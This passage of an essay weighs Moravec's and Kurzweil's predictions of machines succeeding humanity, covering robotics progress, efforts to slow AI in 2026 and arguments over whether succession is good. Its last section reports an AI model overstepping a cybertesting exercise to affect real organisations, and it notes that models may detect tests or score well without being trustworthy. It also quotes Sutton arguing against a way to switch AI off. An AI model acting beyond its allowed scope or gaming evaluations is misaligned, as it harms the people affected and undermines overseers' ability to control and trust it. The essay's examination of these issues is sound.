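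| Generation | Dates | MIPS | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard | 2000–2010 | 5,000 | Seeing, moving and handling things well enough for simple chores |
| Mouse | 2010–2020 | 100,000 | Learning from success and failure |
| Monkey | 2020–2030 | 5 million | Rehearsing tasks in a simulated world |
| Human | 2030–2040 | 100 million | Reasoning |

Moravec illustrates the first three generations of robots with the task of making beef Stroganoff in a cramped kitchen. The lizard-generation robot bangs its elbow every time, until somebody rewrites its program. The mouse-generation robot bangs its elbow repeatedly but gradually learns to use its other hand. The monkey-generation robot practices the dish many times in simulation and gets it right when it cooks for real. A human-generation robot, told that water is running in the bathtub, would infer that the bath will overflow and would go to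 turn off the tap.

Moravec expected robots to succeed first in industry, moving goods, cleaning floors and patrolling buildings. He thought the first home robots would probably be small vacuum cleaners that learned their way around and returned to a dock to recharge and empty themselves. Vacuum cleaners of this kind are now common. By about 2010 he expected a generation he compared to lizards, with robots as big as people that could do almost any simple chore. That generation still hasn't fully arrived.

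*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) surveyed what robots could do without human control in February 2026. Robots were delivering food in several cities, and in some warehouses they picked up items of all shapes with more than 99 percent reliability. Most household work was still at the laboratory stage. Folding laundry and tidying were closest to practical use, because robots had managed both in unfamiliar homes. No robot had completed a whole recipe for a dish like pasta or salad. In the best attempt at building IKEA furniture, a robot held the planks while a person drove all the screws.

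Figure, a Californian company, tested its humanoid robots in 30 unfamiliar homes on chores such as making beds and folding towels. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that the robots completed the whole task in 56 percent of trials. Moravec thought that customers would reject a robot that made a serious mistake more than once in six months. A robot doing ten chores a day would have to succeed about 99.95 percent of the time to meet that standard.

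1X's NEO, a humanoid robot for the home, is already on sale for $20,000. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, admires its hands, which can sense touch and control their grip, but thinks the robot needs to work more reliably on its own before it can handle everyday chores. The Russian magazine Компьютерра, in *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), calls it awkward that a person wearing a virtual-reality headset controls the robot.

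Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives a more pessimistic figure, putting robots' success rate on "real household tasks" at 12 percent. eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* traces the number to BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark of household activities. But competitors in the BEHAVIOR challenge control simulated robots in a simulated house, according to Stanford HAI's *BEHAVIOR Challenge Charts the Way Forward for Domestic Robotics*. The low score is therefore evidence about planning and control over long tasks, not about how often physical robots drop things.

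A lack of computing power doesn't explain the delay. Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a computer for robots that went on sale in 2025 for about $3,500, can perform several hundred trillion 8-bit operations a second. That is more than Moravec allotted to his human-level generation of robots and roughly 100,000 times what he allotted to the lizard-level one.

Moravec's generations of robots have also arrived out of order. Some developers now teach robots basic handling skills, which he assigned to the lizard generation, by training them in enormous numbers of simulations, which he expected to be the special ability of the later monkey generation. Machines have become better at reasoning, which he put last, than at almost anything else.

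### Proofs before housework

AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, before it could reliably make a bed. The hypothesis is a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof on 20 November 2026, which he had found with Claude, Anthropic's AI model (Rubinstein, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The proof fills about 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the day after its release (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

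The best models still make odd mistakes when they look at pictures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer in a minute or two, such as how many mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. Errors of visual perception caused 73 percent of the wrong answers. On a larger set of candidate questions, people scored highest on vision (84 percent) and lowest on mathematics and step-by-step procedures (76 percent). The order was reversed for the models, which scored 98 percent on mathematics and 83 percent on vision in the final set.

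These numbers exaggerate the problem somewhat, because more than half of the questions included a picture and the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. Questions with a picture still produced about twice as many wrong answers per question as those without one. The top five models answered 96 to 98 percent of all the questions correctly on a single try, so they interpret pictures fairly well.

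Giving the models more time to reason produced better evidence of a real difference. It raised the score of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on mathematics and procedures from 55 to 97.5 percent, on a strict measure requiring repeated success. Its vision score rose only from 67 to 70 percent. Another set of tests, *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), examined 8,573 failures on visual intuition tasks and attributed 53 percent to perception, 41 percent to wrong inferences about something the picture didn't directly show, and only 5 percent to abstract reasoning.

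Moravec had noticed the same pattern decades earlier, writing in *Mind Children* that it is fairly easy to give computers adult skill at checkers or intelligence tests, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. This observation is now known as Moravec's paradox. In 1995 he pointed out that his university had built computers that played chess like grandmasters, but no robot could see and pick up the pieces as well as an ordinary person.

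Moravec attributed the paradox to evolution. Our ancestors have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and those who did it badly tended to die. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so evolution has had little time to improve it. Seeing seems easier to us than mathematics because we are much better at it.

Moravec expected reasoning to come last in robots, but he thought ordinary AI programs would become superhuman reasoners in the meantime. He also thought these programs' symbols would mean nothing until a robot's simulation of the world connected them to real objects. He complained that a medical program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle, because it had no information about what a bicycle was. He didn't foresee that a program could learn a great deal about bicycles from text. Language models acquired much of the common sense he thought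 would require a body, and did so before robots could repair a bicycle.

### How much evolution explains

The most accurate forecasts relied little on evolution. Moravec based his date for cheap hardware on a price trend and a comparison with the retina. He needed biology to estimate the size of the task, but not to know how the retina evolved. His two main predictions from the course of evolution, that smart machines would arrive by 2010 and that robots would progress in sequence from lizard-like to human-like intelligence, did not come true.

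The sequence failed for a reason he could have spotted. Each of our ancestors had to stay alive, and an animal that can't find food leaves no descendants, however well it reasons. Evolution therefore had to produce seeing and moving before abstract thought, whether or not they were easier. A machine doesn't need to find a wall socket, because a person plugs it in. Engineers can build the reasoning first and leave the rest for later, so we can't predict the order in which machines will acquire abilities from the order in which animals evolved them.

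Moravec's paradox uses evolution differently, treating the age of a skill as a sign of how hard it is to copy. This has worked better, but there are exceptions. Recognising faces and voices is an ancient ability, yet machines could do both well years before they could write a decent essay. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has argued that the paradox mostly reflects what AI researchers find worth working on. In his account, they pay less attention to tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both, so the remaining tasks make it look like a general rule that what is easy for one is hard for the other. *Humanity's First Exam* can't answer this criticism, because its questions were deliberately chosen to be easy for people and hard for machines.

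The supply of examples may explain the order better. People have put vast numbers of sentences, photographs and recordings online, but very few records of exactly how hard to grip a wet glass. Figure's household trials support this explanation. They tested skills that took evolution hundreds of millions of years to develop. Figure's system completed 56 percent of the trials when its training included months of the company's data on human behaviour, but only 9 percent without that data.

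The two explanations are partly connected. We use our oldest skills, such as standing up, without thinking about them, so we can't describe them well and seldom try to. Mathematicians, by contrast, write out the steps of their proofs. A skill's age could therefore have made it harder for machines to learn by keeping it out of the written record, and recording people's movements might remove much of that difficulty.

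### How Franklin's doubts fared

Franklin rightly warned that predictions often fail. Smart machines didn't arrive by 2010, and the cheap computer that Kurzweil expected to match the human brain didn't arrive by 2020. But the date Moravec gave in 1998 for hardware to match the brain held up, and Kurzweil's date for a machine to pass the Turing test may prove too late.

His doubt about growth curves has not proved right so far. Computing hasn't kept up the yearly doubling of the late 1990s, but performance per dollar was still rising by about half each year more than thirty years after *Mind Children* came out. As with any S-curve, though, we can infer little from this about where growth will level off.

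Doubts that computing power would supply the program for intelligence proved correct for about twenty years. In 2002, Japan's Earth Simulator performed some 36 trillion operations a second. This exceeded the 10 trillion that Moravec had estimated a machine would need to match a human brain, and it came eight years earlier than he had predicted for supercomputers. The machine modelled the climate very well, but nobody knew how to program it to think.

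But when the programs came, they came largely from computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and that one of the largest training runs, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The Earth Simulator, which was fast enough to run a mind by Moravec's standard, would have needed more than 400,000 years to perform that many.

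Better methods mattered as well. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming has been falling five- to tenfold a year. Cheaper chips account for a factor of only about 1.5. The remaining factor of three to seven must come from elsewhere, including programs that get more out of the same hardware and competition between companies. Franklin said faster computers wouldn't bring such software improvements by themselves.

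## Whether the succession is inevitable

Moravec and Kurzweil could date the arrival of thinking machines only by assuming that people would keep trying to build them. Both also argued that people have little choice. Their view combines three claims: that people can build such machines, that competition will lead them to do it, and that nobody could stop it. The kidney trade shows that something can be possible and in demand yet still be largely prevented. Surgeons can transplant a kidney from a paid donor, and plenty of patients would pay for one, but almost every country except Iran forbids the sale. A black market exists, but most transplants don't involve it.

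By late 2026 there was little reason to doubt that people can build the machines. In Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman say the singularity has begun. According to the article, people still choose the research goals, check the results and oversee the computers. People could still intervene at those points.

### The argument from competition

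Moravec's argument began with markets. In 1978 he observed that each fall in the price of computing brought in new customers, whose money paid for the next advance. He noted that prices could drop a hundredfold in five years when transistors became cheap enough for radios, and later for calculators and watches. Nobody involved had to want an intelligent machine, because customers would arrive at one purchase by purchase. In 1995 he told Platt that they would buy a robot that cleans, then one that learns, then one that claims to be conscious, then one that is cleverer still. He compared people like himself to "mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder".

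People's free choices can add up to a result that none of them chose and none could prevent alone, as in a traffic jam. Purchases can work this way, although they are an odd example of something nobody can stop, because each one is voluntary.

*Mind Children* applies the argument to nations. If the United States gave up technological development, Moravec writes, it would soon fall behind its enemies' armies or its trading partners' economies, and the ideals behind the decision would stop mattering. Shulman (2011) explains why even a short lead in AI could tempt a government. A country slightly behind in ordinary weapons can still deter an attack with older ones, including nuclear bombs. But if AI greatly sped up research, a lead of a few months could become a lead of many technological generations. Both sides therefore have a reason to race, though whichever side expects to lose also has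 a strong reason to want a treaty.

The standard model of this situation is the prisoner's dilemma, which Axios names in the title of *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Suppose two companies each decide whether to slow down or race, and the numbers show how good the outcome is for the company choosing.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
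| Company slows down | 3 | 1 |
| Company races | 4 | 2 |

Each company does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and get 2, although both would get 3 by slowing down. A penalty of 2 points for racing would change the bottom row to 2 and 0, making slowing down better in both columns. The model therefore explains why a company won't slow down alone, but it doesn't rule out companies slowing down together. The payoffs are also based on the assumption that the winner benefits from winning. If racing alone was likely to end in a disaster that ruined the winner too, its payoff might fall below 3, and a company would then do better to slow down as long as its rival did.

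A penalty works only if it reaches everybody. If 20 developers each independently had a 95 percent chance of keeping an agreement, the chance that all of them kept it would be only 36 percent. This is a serious problem for any agreement that a single defector could ruin, and it gets worse as more developers become able to defect.

In *Robot*, Moravec supports the argument with an example from natural history, which Bill Joy quotes in his magazine essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). Moravec writes that northern mammals eliminated almost all the southern marsupials after a land bridge joined the Americas, and he expects superior robots to do the same to humans "in a completely free marketplace". The example is weaker than he suggests, because South America's large marsupial-like predators seem to have died out before their northern counterparts arrived, and about a hundred species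 of opossum still live there. Moravec also concedes that we don't live in a completely free marketplace, because governments tax and regulate. His prediction therefore depends on what governments do, which is the point in dispute.

Kurzweil relies more on the historical record. He often points out that computing grew smoothly through two world wars and the Great Depression. But those events gave governments reasons to buy computing machinery. The American Social Security Act of 1935 created an enormous amount of record-keeping for IBM's punched-card machines. During the Second World War, governments funded Colossus, which helped to break German codes, and ENIAC, which was designed to calculate artillery tables. The record shows that growth can survive upheaval, but it includes no case of the major powers trying to stop people from making better computers, so it can't show that they would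 fail. Much of the recent growth in AI computing has also come from higher spending, which companies can cut and governments can restrict.

### Joy's case for giving up some research

Joy was a co-founder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, and had written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system. He became alarmed after meeting Kurzweil in a hotel bar in 1998. He accepted most of the forecast, including that computers by 2030 would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. But he rejected the consoling idea that robots would be humanity's descendants, writing that they "would in no sense be our children".

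Joy feared robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology because a robot, a microbe or a microscopic machine might copy itself, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He also expected small groups to be able to use these technologies with knowledge alone, while building nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large facilities. He thought that moving into space would leave most people behind, and that defensive technology might be as dangerous as the threat it was meant to stop, since an artificial immune system for the planet could attack the life it was supposed to protect. He concluded that people should limit the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

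One of Joy's worries supports a different version of the claim that nobody could stop the machines. Kurzweil had reprinted a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber. Joy called Kaczynski's murders criminally insane but saw some merit in the passage's reasoning. Kaczynski describes people letting machines make more and more decisions because the machines decide better, until society is so complicated that switching them off "would amount to suicide". If he is right, people can stop the process early on but not later, and they could lose their chance by waiting for proof of danger.

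Joy's model for giving up a technology was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, followed by the international convention of 1972. That precedent is less encouraging than he suggests, because the Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly ran a vast biological weapons program. The United States came to no obvious harm, partly because it still had nuclear weapons. So a country can give up a technology without succumbing to its rivals, contrary to Moravec's prediction, but its rivals won't necessarily give it up too.

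He also describes how work on the atomic bomb continued after Germany's surrender had removed the original reason for it, and he blames the momentum that had built up. The physicist Joseph Rotblat had left the project on grounds of conscience in late 1944, and the work went on without him. That fits Moravec's remark about mosquitoes. But the government funding the project could have ended it.

### Kurzweil's reply

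Kurzweil answers Joy at length in *The Singularity Is Near*. He argues that dangerous technology grows out of hundreds of small advances, most of them useful, so a government couldn't close it off as a separate field. The knowledge that helps a biologist cure a disease also helps somebody design one. He says a broad ban would need something like a totalitarian state to enforce it. The least responsible people would continue the work underground, while responsible ones would lack the tools to defend everyone else. Patients would also go without treatments. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), an earlier reply published at Extropy.org, also called Joy's proposal unrealistic.

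Kurzweil accepts narrow limits. He endorses guidelines against building nanomachines that can reproduce by themselves in the natural environment. He also favours designs that make such machines fetch their instructions from a central source, so that people could cut them off. As evidence that defences can keep up, he cites computer viruses, which have never destroyed the networks they infect. Joy had already pointed out that a virus can at worst disable a machine or a network, while a self-copying organism could do much greater physical damage.

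Kurzweil is right that nobody could ban "robotics" without banning many things people want. But his narrow limits on nanomachines also require someone to detect and punish violations. If he accepts that this is possible for nanomachines, he can't object in principle to doing it for some kinds of AI research. He and Joy then disagree mainly about how broad a limit can be before it becomes unenforceable.

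### Technologies that people have held back

Human reproductive cloning is the most often cited case of technological restraint. Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, and Chinese researchers announced cloned monkeys in 2018, but nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned human baby. Many countries ban the procedure, although the United States has no federal law against it. Restraint has required little sacrifice, because few people want a clone, a company or an army would gain almost nothing from cloning a person, and the risks are severe. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 reconstructed eggs.

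Other cases involve larger temptations.

| Technology | Gain from going ahead alone | Main help or obstacle to control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reproductive cloning | Very small | Little demand and many failures | No confirmed birth |
| Biological weapons | Modest for a nuclear power | Laboratories are easy to hide | The United States stopped; the Soviet Union cheated |
| Nuclear weapons | Large | Bomb material is scarce and hard to make | Nine countries have them |
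| Genetically modified crops in the European Union | Moderate | Fields are easy to inspect | Rare there, common elsewhere |
| Advanced AI | Very large | Few chip factories, but software is easy to copy | Undecided |

Nuclear weapons are probably the closest comparison. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Treaties, alliances and control over materials kept the number far lower, despite the military advantage of having them. But these measures didn't prevent the weapons from existing, and preventing succession might require that no one ever build the dangerous machine.

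European farmers have done without most genetically modified crops for decades and stayed in business, but Europe imports large amounts of modified soya to feed its livestock. A region that renounced advanced AI might similarly keep its own rules while depending on machines built elsewhere.

Advanced chips give governments a way to control AI that they never had with cloning. Training the largest models takes huge numbers of them, and they come from a few factories and need as much electricity as whole power stations produce. Better training methods gradually weaken this control by reducing the computing required. If the computing needed to train a model of a given ability fell fivefold a year, a limit set just below that amount would have to be 25 times lower after two years to have the same effect. Chip controls could therefore delay more capable models, but governments would have to keep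 tightening the limits and inspecting ever smaller facilities.

### The attempts to slow AI in 2026

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* reported 1,134 signatories on the day the statement came out, and the number later rose to 1,386. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

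The signatories of the statement ask for the means to slow down, not an immediate slowdown. They accept Moravec's premise that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, but they treat it as a reason to coordinate. The statement's target is fairly narrow, so it is closer to what Kurzweil was prepared to accept than to what Joy wanted. Still, the signatories think the world lacks the tools to do even this much.

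Four months later, Anthropic acted alone. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), it postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei called the delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day, so investors evidently weren't alarmed, though a single day's trading proves little. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei nevertheless calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

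The six-week delay may make very little difference. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

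Amodei's other proposal, which would do more, is to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help develop the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are longer than the waits because the wait recurs with each new model, but they stay fairly short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The mathematician Olle Häggström was unimpressed by the 14-day wait, and his *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

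Someone who thinks the succession is inevitable can point out that a leading company made what it considered a real sacrifice and gained a delay of perhaps three days. But these measures were small, and longer waits produce longer delays in the same model. The estimates are therefore evidence against the idea that nobody can influence the date, but they don't support the idea that one company can change it much. Both sets of figures come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

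The argument from national rivalry also assumes that China would keep its speed if the United States slowed down. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *How to pace the US frontier*. They argue that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies learn from the outputs of American models and might steal American methods. A modest American slowdown would therefore be safer than Moravec's argument implies. Lifland thinks a longer one would probably require China's agreement, because making superintelligence safe could take many years, much longer than the American lead.

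Oscar reports in *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI* that a panel of forecasters from the Swift Centre gave a 19 percent chance that deliberate restraint would delay AI capable of nearly all white-collar work by a year or more. Such a delay would only postpone the machines. Preventing a succession altogether would require lasting restraint, or machines that people could keep under control.

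### Steering an evolutionary process

Moravec told Platt that progress is "inflicted" on people, just as natural evolution is. But he had written earlier, in *Mind Children*, that evolution, Richard Dawkins's "blind watchmaker", has given us partial sight, and that we can guide its hand "if we choose". The view in *Mind Children* is more accurate, because selection can continue while people influence which variants leave more successors, as it does in dog breeding.

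People have already departed from what natural selection favours in their own species. Other things being equal, it favours those who leave more surviving children, yet the average number of children per woman worldwide has fallen from about five in the 1960s to fewer than two and a half. Most of these parents had contraceptives and wanted smaller families, and were not trying to redirect human evolution. Selection may eventually favour people who want larger families, so steering an evolutionary process can take continued effort. Whether people can make that effort with AI depends on who can build the machines, who can detect them and who would enforce an agreement. Those questions remain open even if the process is called evolution.

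## Whether the succession would be good

Even if governments and companies could prevent a succession, they would still have to decide whether to. Moravec and Kurzweil look forward to the machines as well as predicting them, partly because they think evolution has been heading this way for billions of years. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Evolution has produced ever more capable minds.
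2. More capable minds are more valuable.
3. Intelligent machines will carry this on, with minds more capable than ours.
4. So we should welcome them, even if they take our place.

Moravec says in almost everything he wrote on the subject that evolution produces more capable minds and that machines will continue the trend. He is less explicit about the premise that more capable minds are worth more, but he complained to Platt about "the same old human soap opera" and promised "far more interesting stories" from the machines. He concludes that we should bow out when we can no longer contribute. Kurzweil accepts all three premises, but his conclusion is milder because he expects us to become the more capable minds ourselves. Franklin asserts none of this outright, and he doesn't claim that a mind higher on his scale is worth more.

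### From evolution to value

T. H. Huxley, Darwin's friend and defender, answered an earlier version of the argument in an Oxford lecture of 1893, *Evolution and Ethics*. Some of his contemporaries thought people could learn how to live by studying how evolution works. Huxley agreed that our moral feelings had evolved, but pointed out that our immoral ones had too, so that "the thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist". He also disliked the word "fittest" because it sounds like "best". He observed that if the climate cooled enough, the fittest plants might be lichens and microscopic algae. He concluded that a society improves morally by fighting the evolutionary process, and later compared civilisation to a garden, which lasts only as long as it is weeded.

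One objection to Huxley, which he accepted, is that the gardener evolved too, so evolution also produced the effort to fight evolution. The same is true of anything people might do about intelligent machines. If evolution gave some people the urge to build successors, it gave others the urge to prevent this, so we can't choose between the two urges by asking which one evolved.

David Hume noticed the underlying problem in 1740, when he complained that writers on morality describe how things are and then suddenly start saying how they ought to be, without explaining the step. The argument for welcoming the machines doesn't make quite this mistake, because it includes the premise that more capable minds are more valuable. But once that premise is included, the history of evolution adds no support. If the premise is true and machines will have more capable minds, the case for them would be just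 as strong even if animal minds had been getting slowly worse for the last ten million years. Nor does a long history of producing more capable minds help the case if the premise is false.

Selection can leave a species worse off even while it flourishes, and a species that loses gets nothing from it. This is a reason to doubt the vaguer hope, which some people may have, that a process which produced us can be relied on to turn out well. One part of Hendrycks's paper is headed "Evolution Is Not for the Good of the Species", and forests illustrate the point. Trees grow tall mainly to avoid one another's shade. If they all stopped at half the height, they would get about the same light with much less wood. But a tree that grew slightly taller than the rest would take its neighbours' light and leave more seeds, so the whole forest ends up putting wood into tall trunks.

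The political scientist Charles Rubin wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* (The New Atlantis, 2003) that nothing in evolutionary theory suggests "any obligation to commit suicide". He is right about that, but he also argues that it makes no evolutionary sense to give up a struggle before it has properly begun. By Hume's standard, evolution can't oblige us to fight the machines either. People who want humanity to survive need reasons that don't come from evolution, and they have many.

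### The value of the minds themselves

The argument is stronger without the appeal to evolution. If machines could feel, lived for ten thousand years, understood things no human being could, and never bullied or murdered anyone, their lives might be better than ours. Most people would save a human being before a mouse, and if asked why, they might mention that people make plans, fall in love and have friendships that last for decades. If abilities like these matter, a being with much greater abilities might matter more than we do. The view that greater abilities stop adding importance at the human level is suspect because it favors us.

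But people don't rank one another this way. A brilliant physicist has no better claim to a place in a lifeboat than her less gifted brother. Perhaps everyone above some threshold counts equally. In that case superintelligent machines would be our equals, and their strong claim to decent treatment would not entitle them to replace us. A successionist could reply that the gap between a superintelligence and a person would be far greater than the gap between any two people. But humans are much more capable than gorillas, and hardly anyone thinks gorillas should welcome extinction.

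To conclude that replacement would be good, we also need a rule for comparing a world with people to one without them. The simplest is to add up the welfare of everyone who ever lives and prefer the larger total. Machines could be so numerous that their total welfare would be far greater than ours. But this is mostly an argument for creating machines, and it gives little support to removing people. The Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the sun's light. If machines can live in space, as Moravec expects, they could leave us the entire planet and still have nearly all the energy in the solar system.

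Somebody who cared only about the total would want that last two-billionth too, if machines could do more with it than we can. By the same rule, it would be right to kill a contented man painlessly to replace him with someone slightly happier, as long as nobody else was affected. Most people think this would be wrong, because the man has a life to lose, whereas the happier person loses nothing by never existing. But if we ignored future people altogether, it would hardly matter whether anyone was alive in three hundred years, and most people think it does. Philosophers haven't agreed on a theory that avoids both problems, so it would be rash to end the human species because one theory favors it.

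There is also nothing obviously wrong with caring more about one's own kind. A father who pulls his daughter out of a fire before a stranger's child isn't claiming that her life has more value than the other child's. Racists also say they are just looking after their own, so this preference can't excuse everything. It wouldn't excuse torturing conscious machines for fun. But people who want humanity to continue are asking very little of machines that don't yet exist, only that they not take our place.

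Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) goes further and rejects a cosmic point of view. It argues that value is "always value to someone", so anyone who says AI would be more valuable than people must say to whom, and we are valuable to ourselves. This is a good answer to people who admire intelligence for its own sake. It is weaker against those who care about how the machines' lives would feel, since a machine with feelings would also be someone, and its life could be valuable to it.

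### Robots as children

In 1995, Platt suggested to Moravec that the machines would bring about our demise. Moravec answered, "But I don't consider it a demise." He said the robots would be "a continuation of us" and would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of the adults.

The comparison between machines and children is partly right, though it fails in several ways. People make and teach both, and have to expect both to do things their makers wouldn't have chosen. Good parents are usually pleased when their children surpass them. People also don't ask their neighbours' permission before having a baby.

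| | Children | Machines that replace us |
|---|---|---|
| Why the older generation disappears | Its members grow old | The machines push people out, or people stop having children |
| Why the newcomers might share its values | A similar brain and body, and years of family life | Training by developers, and later whatever the machines decide to keep |
| Who agrees to it | The parents, at little cost to anyone else | Some companies and customers, on behalf of everybody |
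| Whether anyone can change course | Each generation decides again | Perhaps nobody can |

The first row is the most damaging. A generation dies whether or not it has children, and having children is how the species avoids extinction. Moravec compares the robots to the next generation but leaves out the human children who would otherwise grow up and have children of their own. If the robots take over, those children would lose their future too.

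Moravec thought the market ensured consent, since nobody would have to buy a robot. But a woman who buys a robot to clean her floors hasn't agreed to let its distant successors have the planet, and neither has a neighbour who didn't buy one. When Platt asked about people who don't love this kind of progress, Moravec answered that they would "get used to it" and ought to enjoy it because everyone would be so rich.

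Billions of couples also make their own decisions about having and raising children, and they raise very different people. If one generation raises its children badly, the next has a chance to do better. Some of these decisions are irreversible, including the decision to have a child, but no couple makes them for the entire species. A handful of companies could make the decision about machine successors within a few years, and it would bind everyone who came afterwards.

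The computer scientist Richard Sutton, who received the Turing Award in 2025, uses the same comparison to argue against controlling AI. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes him from an essay that David A. Price wrote for the Wall Street Journal. Sutton asks whether you would want a button that could turn your child off for doing the wrong thing. You wouldn't, but parents control almost everything a small child does, and societies lock up dangerous adults. They manage without the button largely because one child can't do much harm. People would feel differently about it if a child could shut down the power grid. Switching a machine off also needn't kill it, since somebody can usually switch it on again. On Moravec's view of identity, nothing would be lost as long as the pattern remained.

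Rubin doubts that machines would treat us as parents, and asks why they wouldn't be more likely to see a defeated competitor as prey. He thinks our moral restraints suit creatures with our biological nature, and that creatures without it are unlikely to find them compelling. That is too confident, because developers can train machines to care about people. Still, evolution won't give machines the affection that the parent–child comparison assumes, so it has to come from somewhere else.

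Moravec had another reason for building robot children, which doesn't depend on how they feel about us. He told Platt that sooner or later we will face something we can't deal with, such as a large comet or an incurable disease, and that radically altered beings could survive it. This is a sensible reason to build machines that deflect comets, and perhaps to settle other planets, but not to be replaced this century. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, ours is roughly 300,000 years old, and the Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years more. Most of the disasters on Moravec's list don't require a remedy nearly as soon as he proposes one.

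### Whether the heirs would keep our values

People might find it easier to accept a succession if the machines shared our values. Moravec expected them to, at least at first, because they would learn from us. By late 2026 there was some evidence about this from AI companies' years of work on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

Some of the evidence is encouraging. An alignment researcher at Anthropic who posts as evhub thinks that most current language models are "pretty well aligned". In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), he compares what Anthropic's model Claude 3 Opus would want, if it knew more and had thought for longer, with what an average human would want under the same conditions. He says the choice is close and he would probably pick Claude. This is a favorable judgment of one of Moravec's "mind children",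 but the same researcher remains very worried about future models.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It argues, among other things, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, partly because of experience with earlier models, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage from several other kinds of misalignment. A commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company had nevertheless raised its rating of the danger from "very low" to "low".

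METR, an outside group that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was also that the risk was low. But their main reason was that the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and they gave much less credit to alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could also veto the review, although the reviewers say that it removed nothing and that their conclusions didn't change.

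Machines would succeed us only after becoming much more capable, so the main reason METR gives for thinking that present models are safe would no longer apply. A bad-tempered two-year-old is harmless because he is small, which doesn't show that he will be a kind adult. METR's review doesn't claim that future machines will reject human values, but the low risk in 2026 is very little evidence about whether they will share them.

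Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had switched on internet access and turned off the model's usual cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. It overstepped while pursuing a goal that humans had given it, so this isn't evidence of a machine with purposes of its own. That distinction may not matter much to the people affected, though, and under a succession everyone would be in their position.

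Better behaviour in tests wouldn't settle the question either. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made the models trustworthy or taught them to do well on the tests. Anthropic's list of limitations includes the possibility that its models detect tests more often than the company believes.

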